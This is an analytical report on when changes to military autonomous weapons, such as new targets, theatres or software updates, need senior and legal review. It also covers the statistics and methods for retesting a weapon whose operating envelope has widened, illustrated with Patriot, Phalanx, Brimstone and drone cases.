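A flow chart in the directive helps officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review. They use it when someone proposes a weapon, or a modification, for formal development or fielding. If an earlier senior approval already covers the weapon, or an exemption applies, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process. The table shows how the chart applies to a new target type, a new theatre and a software update.

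| Proposed change | Senior review |
|---|---|
| A supervised base-defence gun adds mortar shells to its targets | No |
| The same gun adds infantry | Yes |
| The same gun moves from a desert outpost to a base beside a town | No |
| An approved autonomous drone that hunts radars moves from a desert to a region with cities | Unclear |
| A semi-autonomous drone gets better recognition software | No |
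| The same drone stops waiting for a person to confirm the target | Yes |
| An approved autonomous drone gets retrained recognition software | Only if the difference is substantial |

Adding infantry triggers review because the exemption covers only equipment, even if the change is a single entry in the gun's list of targets. Vehicles are harder to classify. The exemption would let the gun fire at a truck bomb speeding towards the gate, because the truck is equipment and the attack leaves little time to respond. The exemption would not cover a truck parked two kilometres away that is not attacking anything, but the same software could fire at both unless its designers limit the gun to vehicles that approach the base.

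The new theatre is the hardest case. A commander who moves the radar-hunting drone is not proposing to develop or field anything, because the drone is already in service, and it is not a modified version, because nobody has altered it. Read literally, the flow chart does not apply. A lawyer could reply that operating environments are among the triggers, and that this trigger would have little effect if the rule applied only when engineers had also changed the weapon.

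Under the directive, combatant commanders, the officers who direct US forces in a region or for a particular function, have a separate duty to use these weapons in line with their design, testing and approval. They may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without senior approval. So the first check on whether the drone may hunt over cities is whether the commander who wants it there notices that its approval did not cover them. With the base-defence gun, the commander needs only to stay within the exemption, which has no condition about what lies behind the target.

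In the software case, much depends on the word "intended". A drone whose code could operate without a person still counts as semi-autonomous if its users intend it to wait for one. Its makers could therefore build in full autonomy and leave it switched off. Senior review would become necessary when the service decided to use it, which may be long after the drones are finished and at the front.

An update that lets a drone find its target again after losing it in smoke is a borderline change. The drone is still intended to be semi-autonomous, although it may sometimes pick the wrong truck.

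### Testing after a change

The testing rules cover more weapons than the review rules do, including exempt and semi-autonomous ones, whichever route a service uses to buy them. When testers recheck a weapon's safety features after a change, they also look for new operating states, meaning new combinations of what the weapon is doing and how it is set up. An update might, for example, create a state in which a gun keeps firing after it loses contact with a separate radar.

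The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order extra tests of each new operating state. If an update changes how a weapon moves between states, such as from standby to automatic fire, the director may order operational tests of the whole weapon.

Moving a weapon to a new place leads to testing less directly. The service must monitor the weapon's surroundings and identify when a change there calls for more testing, which helps only if the people who notice the change can get a test ordered.

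### Waivers and the number of reviews

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review at the request of one of the four reviewing officials. The separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver and does not require anyone to carry out the missed review later. Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the waiver among the policy's significant loopholes.

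There is a good case for allowing waivers. When insurgents were shelling American bases in Iraq in 2004, a long delay would have led to deaths. A US waiver also requires a named official to take responsibility, whereas Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous operation has no published procedure for exceptions.

The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees of each waiver within 30 days. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. They recommend a further notice whenever officials extend a waiver, because it could otherwise last for years without Congress reviewing it again.

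The only public count of senior reviews appears to date from 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet had to undergo one, nearly seven years after the first version of the directive. The Congressional Research Service found the same that year. A spokesperson later told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular system. Since fiscal year 2025 Congress has required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so the defence committees may know the current number.

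A count of zero is hard to interpret. It may mean that the United States built no weapons that needed review, perhaps because programme managers did not want to face the reviewers. In that case the rule limited autonomy without anyone having to refuse a request. Or the exemptions may have covered everything people wanted to build. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested another explanation. He told Breaking Defense that under the 2012 version it was not necessarily clear whom to approach or how to start a review, and he credited the 2023 text with providing "the mechanics".

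### The rewrite of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review of it. According to CSIS, this gives the directive a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

The memorandum does not specify which approvals to keep. It calls for both rigorous testing and an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Engineers should want robustness, because an enemy will not keep to the conditions in an approval. But a commander could take a weapon's robustness as a reason to use it in conditions nobody has approved.

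Accounts conflict on whether the department has issued the new version. On 13 August 2026, three weeks before the 3 September deadline, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still dated the directive 25 January 2023 and recorded no change. (The Pentagon has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The directive's status after 13 August is less certain. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but that notice need not be public. The 2023 text is the latest version that an official source confirms.

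There are serious arguments for rewriting the present rules. Senior officials have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The rules also suit ships and missiles that change every few years better than drones whose developers retrain the software every few weeks. If every retrained model went to three senior officials, they would either delay urgent fixes or start approving them without much scrutiny. Officials could avoid some of these problems without a rewrite by approving a carefully tested range of changes in advance, but this would give programme managers a reason to request the widest possible range.

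Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, raised the main objection in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum (Gallego 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians in allied countries. He argued that such an accident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights, which gives enemies a motive to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. The Patriot shootdowns show that friendly fire is a real risk, although the current directive exempts that weapon.

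Yearly revision gives officials a regular chance to correct a rule that has failed, but also to loosen one slightly. After several years of small changes, a rule could be much weaker without anyone having decided that it should be.

### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027 five days after the memorandum. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of them. The draft would also write the senior review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by revising a directive.

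The draft requires that operators be able to supervise these weapons and to intervene in or end an attack. It also requires records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. These records would have been useful after the Ukrainian trials, where the drones sent back no pictures. The rule on intervention could be harder to apply, because a drone that loses its radio link over the last 500 metres cannot receive an order to stop. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a chance to intervene before the link fails is enough.

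An incident repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they show how a weapon goes wrong before anyone dies. When a Patriot crew held its fire on a second F/A-18 in 2003, the false symbol on its screen was as much a warning as the one that led to Lieutenant White's death. But the Army already had such warnings from its exercises, so a repository would help only if the people who read it could restrict a weapon.

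The draft would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against enemies who adapt to them, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Under the directive, the office already decides when a new operating state needs extra tests. With a third of its budget, it could examine fewer changes just as software updates become more frequent.

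Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate text does not directly address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion. It allows a year after enactment for a new policy, and requires procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an attack. Liang judged it uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions.

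### Pressure for faster approval

In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Much of what the Pentagon has done since follows from that view. In July he ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). A four-star officer would lead it, and it is meant to address an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology (Oliverio 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term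 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

As a combatant commander, the officer in charge would have to keep autonomous weapons within their approvals while leading an organisation meant to get them into use faster, and these duties clearly conflict. The arrangement could still help, because specialists who handle these weapons every day should be quicker to notice that one has left its envelope than a regional headquarters with only a few of them. The Senate draft proposes a similar command but would have it operate through the other combatant commands, which would leave more people who could object.

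In November Hegseth issued a corrected version of new counter-drone guidance, which aims to reform the Pentagon's lengthy process for buying and fielding weapons that stop drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). An approval process for such weapons should consider the people whom a drone may kill while a request waits for a signature.

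However, most counter-drone weapons that fire automatically are probably exempt from senior review because they are supervised defences against equipment. Faster approval would therefore mainly shorten the ordinary acquisition process, where officials check exempt weapons before they go into use. This need not weaken the checks if it cuts only the time that requests spend waiting for a decision. If it cuts testing, the exempt weapons, which already have the fewest reviewers, will lose part of the scrutiny they still get.

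Ordinary checks also have weaknesses already. In October 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covered a congressional watchdog's survey of Pentagon AI projects, including weapons with target recognition. Officials said that some projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

Suppliers have tried to limit envelopes too. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against it. The June memorandum then required contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. There is a strong argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army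 fights. But if they do, the limits on such a weapon depend entirely on how well the government's own approvals work.

### Legal review under Article 36

Any country that develops or buys weapons may have to decide when a change is big enough to need approval. The main international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

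More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so it has no treaty obligation under Article 36. The Pentagon still reviews new weapons as a matter of policy, and began doing so before the protocol existed. Israel and India are also not parties.

Article 36 does not define "new". The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews recommends reviewing an existing weapon after a modification that alters its function, as well as any weapon modified after it has passed a review. On that view, turning a piloted drone into one that chooses its own targets plainly requires a review, while adding a better camera probably does not. Retraining a recognition model falls between the two, because the weapon's function is nominally the same but it may now attack different objects.

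A weapon that one state already uses can also be new to another. Britain had used Brimstone for years when it sent the missile to Ukraine in 2022, but Ukraine was acquiring it for the first time and so had its own duty to review it, however urgent the request.

Article 36 may cover the use of an unchanged weapon in new surroundings, which the US flow chart does not. A "method of warfare" is a way of using weapons, so sending the same drone to search cities instead of desert could arguably count as a new method. Few legal advisers would apply this to every move between bases, which would make the article unworkable. The argument is strongest when the new surroundings change what the weapon is likely to hit.

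US policy is more explicit on modifications. The directive requires a legal review whenever a service intends to acquire, procure or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. This requirement also covers weapons exempt from senior review, so lawyers should examine a change to Phalanx even though the three senior officials need not. If the gun were only moved, however, there would be no modification for the lawyers to examine.

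Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the results. In the United States, the military departments are responsible for the reviews, and the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates them for weapons that need senior approval. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre have carried them out. Only a minority of the treaty's parties have publicly described a regular review procedure. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so Russia would not have to disclose any review of the autonomous Molniya.

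A legal review assesses a weapon, while separate rules govern each attack. Lawyers check whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects. They might well have concluded that the Molniya could lawfully be used against an isolated fuel depot, but that would not have made it lawful to send one to a filling station in a city. A useful review of an autonomous weapon therefore has to state where and under what conditions its conclusion holds. If commanders receive the review, they can then see whether its conclusion still applies when they move the weapon.

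### Limits proposed in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, first in informal meetings and since 2017 in a formal group of experts. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a preemptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not support a ban, and argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. In 2023 it issued a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

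The experts' December 2025 draft includes limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements. These would fill some of the gaps in the American directive, which has no separate trigger for duration, and would make autonomy creep easier to see. If a state must record that a drone may search ten square kilometres for 20 minutes, an officer who wants an hour has to get someone to agree to change the written limit.

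A duty to set a limit is weak because it doesn't restrict how generous the limit may be. Unless states agree on figures, one army could allow 20 minutes and another 20 hours, and both would have complied. Figures would be hard to agree on, because 20 hours may be harmless for a weapon that attacks only submarines in a war zone, while five minutes may be too long for one that attacks trucks near a town. A limit that depends on the target and the surroundings makes more sense than a single number, though it leaves more to each state's judgement.

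The final elements that the group adopted in September 2026, in time for the November review conference, are not binding. The group's task was to draft elements of an instrument without settling whether it would be a treaty, and any binding text would still have to be negotiated and ratified. The CCW's 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war entered into force three years after it was adopted, and it binds only the states that accepted it.

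Because the CCW works by consensus, a single state can block or weaken a text. Austria's complaint about late deletions in September suggests that this is a real problem. But a treaty without the states that build most of these weapons would not change those weapons' envelopes, so negotiators may reasonably prefer a weaker text that the United States and Russia accept.

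## How much testing a wider envelope needs

When a change to an American weapon creates a new operating state, the Pentagon's test office can order more tests, but the directive does not set a number of trials. Testers can use statistics to calculate a minimum from the failure rate the army will accept, how sure it wants to be of the result, and the number of combinations of conditions in the envelope.

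### Counting trials without a failure

If a weapon fails with probability p in each engagement, and one engagement doesn't affect the next, the chance of n engagements without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A weapon that fails 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure, so such a result is poor evidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

Testers therefore choose n so large that a weapon with failure rate p would rarely pass. If a is the chance of passing that they will tolerate, they need (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

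n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, or 299 trials without a failure. At this confidence level, the number of trials needed is close to three divided by the failure rate when that rate is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
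| 0.001% | 299,572 |

The last row is the error rate that a system like Patriot might need in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Makers of self-driving cars also have to show very low failure rates. According to *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025), a car might need to drive about 844 million miles without a failure to show, with 95% confidence and a safety factor of two, that its failure rate is half that of human drivers.

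Published weapons trials are much smaller. The best possible result in the Ukrainian ministry's drone test, two hits from two attempts, only rules out a failure rate above about 78%. The RAF's 21 hits from 22 Brimstones rule out a miss rate above about 20%.

For the invented base-defence gun, a 1% limit requires 299 trials for each combination of conditions. The original envelope had 2 combinations, so it needed 598 trials. The six additions raise the number of combinations to 48, which would need 14,352 trials if the army tested each one separately.

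Even 14,352 trials may be too few, because each of the 48 bounds has its own 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the army would need 684 failure-free trials per combination, or 32,832 in total. It should also expect some failures, since a gun that fails 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the rate the requirement allows, would still fail about 14 times in 14,352 trials. A sensible plan allows for this in advance, and a test that permits one failure needs 473 trials per combination instead of 299.

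The army also has to decide what counts as a failure. A gun can miss a rocket or fire at an airliner, and a test with only rockets doesn't measure how often it fires at airliners. If the army wants a 1% limit on each error, it needs 299 trials with hostile objects and 299 with harmless ones in each combination, which doubles the total.

### What a small untested share does

Suppose thorough tests have shown that the gun fails less than 1% of the time in its old conditions. The army then moves it, and 10% of its engagements now fall in conditions nobody has tested. As far as anyone knows, the gun could fail every time in those conditions, so the evidence shows only that its overall failure rate is below 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

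No engineer would expect the gun to fail every time in the new conditions, but until it is tested there, that expectation rests on judgement alone. Even a few trials lower the bound on the failure rate a great deal. If 30 trials in the new conditions produce no failures, the bound there is 9.5%. With 10% of engagements in the new conditions and a 1% bound for the rest, the overall bound falls to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9.5%, or about 1.85%. The 1% and 9.5% bounds each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the overall bound holds with at least 90% confidence. Another 269 trials without a failure would lower it only to 1%.

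An army in a hurry therefore has good reason to run 30 trials instead of none. But the overall figure is an average. If the new conditions are bases beside towns, people in those towns live with a gun that might fail up to 9.5% of the time, however well it works in the desert. And if the fighting moves so that half the engagements fall in the new conditions, the same tests can show only that the overall failure rate is below about 5%.

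### When one condition is evidence for another

Few engineers would run all 14,352 trials, because results from one condition can be evidence about another. If one test can cover both day and night, as it may for a radar-guided gun, the 48 combinations fall to 24 and the trials to 7,176.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists combinatorial testing as one method. Testers choose a small set of combinations that still covers the interactions between conditions. For the gun, 12 combinations can include every pair of conditions, such as mortar shells at a port or jamming at night. At 299 trials each, they require 3,588 trials. If no fault needs more than two conditions to trigger it, these trials can expose every fault. They could still miss a fault that appears only when mortar shells are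 fired over a town under jamming.

If the failure rate were the same in every combination, 299 trials spread over all 48 would be enough. The number of trials needed is therefore somewhere between 299 and 14,352 (299 for each combination), depending on how well engineers understand why the weapon works.

Testers usually understand radar tracking much better than image recognition. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in the input can change a model's output, and some models are too opaque for anyone to explain why. Both problems make it harder to generalise from one test to another.

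Evidence from old conditions sometimes still applies to new ones. Jamming of the radio link does not alter the picture from a drone's camera, so trials without jamming are good evidence about recognition under jamming, though not about navigation. Trials in one desert are probably good evidence about a similar desert, particularly if testers compare images from both and find them alike. Old results are much weaker evidence when the picture changes, as when a drone gets a thermal camera, flies over snow for the first time, or carries its camera at a steeper angle. Even then, a small sample from the new conditions will often show whether the old results hold.

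*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) quantifies this kind of transfer. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven through autumn and winter without a failure and now has to drive in spring and summer. Bad conditions make up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones, so the paper assumes an assessor who is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

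In that example, old evidence therefore counts about an eighth as much as new evidence, and it counts that much only because the assessor has reason to think the new conditions are no worse. An army that moves a gun from a desert outpost to the edge of a town should usually expect the new conditions to be worse. The calculation also assumes that the car's software doesn't change.

Trials within a single condition can also be too similar. If testers drive the same truck down the same track ten times in an afternoon, the ten results may always agree. In that case, 300 such runs provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the bound goes back up from 1% to 9.5%. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), more clean runs may then add little confidence unless the assessor has other evidence that rules out pessimistic explanations for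 the clean results.

### The "proven in use" argument

A commander may reply that the weapon has already passed its tests in combat. The argument has merit because combat involves real enemies, bad weather and tired crews, and can produce far more trials than a test range. Two civilian safety standards, IEC 61508 for industrial equipment and ISO 26262 for cars, accept a version of this argument, called "proven in use".

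Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, derive the conditions for such an argument from the statistics of rare failures. The old and new environments must be similar, the product must be essentially the same, and users must be able to observe every failure and must record it, along with all the time in use. They write that engineers usually have to treat a component as a different one after a bug fix.

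Their example of a changed environment is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which failed in 1996. Engineers had reused a navigation unit that had worked well on Ariane 4, and had tested it less because of that record. Ariane 5 accelerated sideways much faster, which crashed the unit's computers, and the autopilot processed their error messages as flight data. The unit itself was unchanged, as a gun is when an army moves it to a new base.

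Operators' practice can change the conditions too. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate very roughly that it had treated 50,000 patients before the first overdose. One fault occurred only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed some practice to type that fast. A drone crew that gets quicker at approving targets might trigger hidden faults in the same way.

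Combat records of autonomous weapons meet these conditions poorly. They come from the old envelope, so they mostly cover situations the weapon has already handled. Failures are also hard to see, because the link to the operator may weaken or break before impact, as it did in the videos of Ukrainian drones that TWZ examined. If a unit sees the result of only one strike in five, 300 strikes without a known wrong target provide only 60 observations. Those rule out a wrong-target rate above 4.9%, but only if the strikes with unseen results were like the others.

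Units also tend to track hit rates, which are the wrong measure for testing a wider envelope because a strike on a civilian van would raise them as much as one on an army truck. The founder of The Fourth Law, for example, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had gone from 20% to 80% with his company's products.

Even a cautious assessor can reach a more optimistic conclusion when the record omits the type of error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger. If the monitor fails once after a long clean run, an assessor who knows only that something failed can regain confidence after enough further clean runs. An equally cautious assessor who knows which kind of failure it was may never regain confidence, because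 a good monitor might almost never fail in that way. To regain it, the second assessor needs separate evidence about how common each kind of error is.

In Ukraine, the proven-in-use argument works best for interceptors, because people notice when a Shahed gets through. It would be much weaker for the same software in a drone that hunts trucks behind the front, where failures are harder to notice.

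### Updates that outrun the tests

Software changes can make a combat record or a test result obsolete within weeks. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies train small recognition models on small datasets so that they can retrain them quickly as the enemy adapts. If an army stopped updating its model to keep the test results valid, the model would soon fail to recognise its targets.

At an assumed rate of 20 live trials a day, 299 trials take 15 days and 14,352 take almost two years. If the developers retrain the model every two weeks, each new version arrives a day before the testers can finish even one combination. They could carry results over from the previous version, but according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), this is probably infeasible for machine-learning components because nobody can explain the models well enough.

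The Pentagon's manual requires operational testing to keep pace with the AI model's development and to continue after fielding. That will be harder if Congress accepts the proposed two-thirds cut to the test office. Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that the race to field AI before China could lead to too little testing, and that armies would then find on the battlefield that their systems don't work as intended.

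One partial answer is to set conditions under which test evidence expires. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices for AI agents that help commanders plan and coordinate. It finds that these methods cannot support broad claims about how such a system will behave, but could support narrower claims about a bounded mission as they mature. Where evidence is missing, it proposes defined expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. For the base-defence gun, evidence might expire with each new software version, or when airliners start using a route above the base.

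### Simulation

A simulator can run trials much faster than a test range can. If each simulated engagement takes ten seconds, ten computers can run 14,352 of them in about four hours. Simulation also lets testers repeat rare or dangerous situations, such as a rocket attack while a helicopter is landing.

The best recent evidence for incremental testing comes from a small satellite. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that points the satellite's sensor at a target while keeping it away from the Sun. The team ran thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests with the software on the satellite's processor, then eight that added the real control hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in the pointing commands before launch. In orbit, the satellite behaved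 much as it had in the simulations.

This is a strong result, with two qualifications. The team made the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position, which testers cannot know exactly in advance. The network also didn't have to recognise anything. Engineers know the physics of a turning satellite very well, whereas a simulated street contains only the vehicles, smoke and people that someone thought to include. For defence software in general, *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) identifies a need for ways to tell when simulated failures are likely to carry over to real operations. An army could check this by running a few hundred engagements both in simulation and on the range, then comparing the results. If the simulator misses failures that occur on the range, thousands of clean simulated runs are weak evidence that the weapon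 is reliable.

Quick trials also make it easier to pass a faulty system by accident. Software that fails 2% of the time will eventually produce 299 clean runs in a row, after about 21,000 attempts on average, which a simulator can complete overnight. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore requires that the clean runs be successive and that testers have observed no other failures, since otherwise almost any system will eventually pass.

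### Staged expansion

Nobody can test an airliner for its whole working life before it carries passengers. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), a new type might make about 1,000 flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had flown more than 62 million. At first, regulators need only enough evidence to cover perhaps six months of flying by a few aircraft. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports another six months with a larger fleet.

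An army could do the same with the gun at a base near a town. After 30 clean trials there, it would still require the operator's consent for each shot and would log every decision the computer would have made alone. If the gun assesses ten objects a day, collecting the other 269 trials takes 27 days, after which the commander could consider automatic mode. The trials come from the site itself, including the airliners that fly near it, and an error by the computer only adds an entry to the log. Someone has to check the log against an independent record, such as the airport's radar, because operators tend to accept the computer's judgment.

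In staged testing, ten sightings a day of the same scheduled flight are not ten independent trials, and a quiet month yields few rockets. The enemy may also hold back a new tactic until the gun is on automatic. Soldiers under daily fire may reasonably refuse to wait 27 days, though they could accept a shorter first stage with a written limit on what it can be taken to show. Staging is hardest for a drone without a radio link, because the crew can't see its decisions and has nothing to log unless it comes back.

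### Monitors and automatic return

The Pentagon's guidebook describes a design called runtime assurance, which tries to keep a system inside its tested conditions while it operates. Separate software checks whether the model's current input or output lies outside the range covered in training and testing. If so, the software hands control to a simpler, more dependable alternative.

Some monitors for weapons are easy to build. A clock can end a drone's search after 20 minutes, and a map can keep it inside a box, as long as jamming doesn't mislead its navigation. A monitor that recognises an unfamiliar scene is harder to build. On the satellite that Hobbs and colleagues describe, a watchdog program trained on simulations began predicting a decline in performance about 900 seconds into the test, and the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. Nearly six minutes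 of warning is impressive, but this is one case, in conditions that the simulations had covered, and a drone 500 metres from a truck may have only 18 seconds before it reaches the truck.

A monitor can lower the bound on failures as much as trials can. Suppose again that 10 of every 100 possible engagements fall in untested conditions, and that the monitor stops the gun in 9 of them. The remaining untested engagement adds at most one failure to the 0.9 from the 90 tested ones, for a total of 1.9 per 100, close to the figure after 30 clean trials. But the army has to test the monitor too. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of unfamiliar conditions takes 29 clean trials, and those trials cover only the kinds of unfamiliar condition that testers thought of.

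The guidebook adds that testers must verify the alternative and the switch to it, including the operator's attention and fatigue if the alternative is a person. For the gun, the alternative is an operator who may have seconds to take over against rockets that the monitor has stopped the gun from engaging, and some of those rockets will land. A drone attacking a truck on a road can usually break off, in which case the drone is lost and the truck survives. Monitors therefore suit attack weapons better than defensive ones.

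A monitor acts before a failure, but an army can also narrow an envelope automatically after one. Under the Pentagon's manual, test organisations are to support alerts, automated disengagement and a return to earlier versions or safer modes when a fielded system performs badly. If a gun fires at a friendly helicopter near a town, for example, every gun with the same software could go back to requiring operator consent at such sites until someone has investigated.

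A rule that reacts to failures works only if someone notices them, so it won't be triggered when a drone destroys the wrong truck out of sight. The rule also needs a sensible threshold. A gun that fails 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 engagements, so a rule that reacts to every miss would often penalize a reliable gun, and crews would learn to work around the rule. One shot at a friendly aircraft should be enough to trigger it, while it could take several missed rockets.

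The army must also keep the old software with the old limits, because the tests that justified the narrower envelope apply only to the version that passed them. It must rehearse the return to the narrower envelope with its crews, because a hurried restriction can be dangerous too, as the Patriot standby order was in 2003.

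## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No published trial of the weapons in these cases comes close to 299 failure-free runs in each new set of conditions. Armies widened the envelopes anyway, for different reasons and with very different results. The main pressure listed in each row of the table is a judgement.

| Case | What widened | Main pressure | Who approved | Retesting on record | Outcome |
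|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Duration | Scuds could come at any hour | Nobody | None before the attack | 28 soldiers dead |
| Patriot in automatic mode, 1991–2003 | Human role | Missiles too fast for a person | No single decision | Exercises with repeated simulated fratricide | Missiles stopped, two allied jets shot down |
| Phalanx Block 1B, 1999 | Targets | Fighting close to shore | US Navy | Evaluation aboard one ship | Still in service |
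| Phalanx on land, 2005 | Targets and place | Shells landing on bases | US Army, by urgent request | Trials just before or during fielding | Defended US bases in Iraq |
| Brimstone at Sebha, 2011 | Human role, for one attack | Many vehicles at once | Commanders | Older trials of smaller salvoes | Seven or eight vehicles seen burning |
| Brimstone in Ukraine, 2022 | Place and launcher | Advancing Russian armour | British government, then Ukrainian forces | None public | In use from May 2022 |
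| Ukrainian guided drones, from 2024 | Conditions, targets, lock distance | Jamming, too few pilots | Defence ministry for bulk purchases, otherwise unclear | One common test | More hits, unknown number on wrong targets |
| Drones near Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | Human role | Not stated | Unknown | None | A couple of soldiers and a truck hit, by the maker's account |
| Drones in Crimea, 2026 | Human role and place | Soldiers' lives, Russian progress | Unknown | Unknown | No deaths reported by 24 August |
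| Russia's autonomous Molniya, 2026 | Human role and conditions | Jamming, loss of pilots | Unknown | Trials over the city itself | Three civilians dead |

### Which pressures recur

Lack of time to react is the oldest of these pressures. It explains automatic fire in Patriot and Phalanx, at sea and on land, and it affects any army that faces fast missiles. It doesn't explain any of the ground-attack drones, because a person has time to check a moving truck or a filling station before an attack.

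Among these cases, jamming has widened engagement envelopes only in the war in Ukraine, where it has done so on both sides. The nearest equivalent elsewhere is distance. The anti-ship Tomahawk had to search for its target on its own because its crew could not track a ship so far beyond the horizon.

The Ukrainian and RAF cases both involve a shortage of personnel, actual or expected. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) reports that planners short of soldiers see the Hornet as a breakthrough. It also says the drone strikes without human intervention, which is more than its crews report. The RAF wanted Brimstone for a similar reason during the Cold War, when it expected to run out of aircrew before it could train new ones.

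A good record, whether or not it was accurate, helped to widen the envelopes of both the Phalanx and Patriot. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence (Bode and Watts, 2021), Patriot's publicised success in 1991 helped lead to its use in automatic mode in 2003. It also made the Army confident enough to use crews with less experience and training. The study notes that the officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. By contrast, the system in the trial near Chasiv Yar had no known track record.

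The opponent's progress matters in every arms race, but in Ukraine the argument is about the opponent's autonomy as well as its weapons. McAuliffe describes Russia and Ukraine as racing toward fully autonomous drones, so each side's trials give the other a reason to run more. American officials make the same argument about competitors the United States is not at war with.

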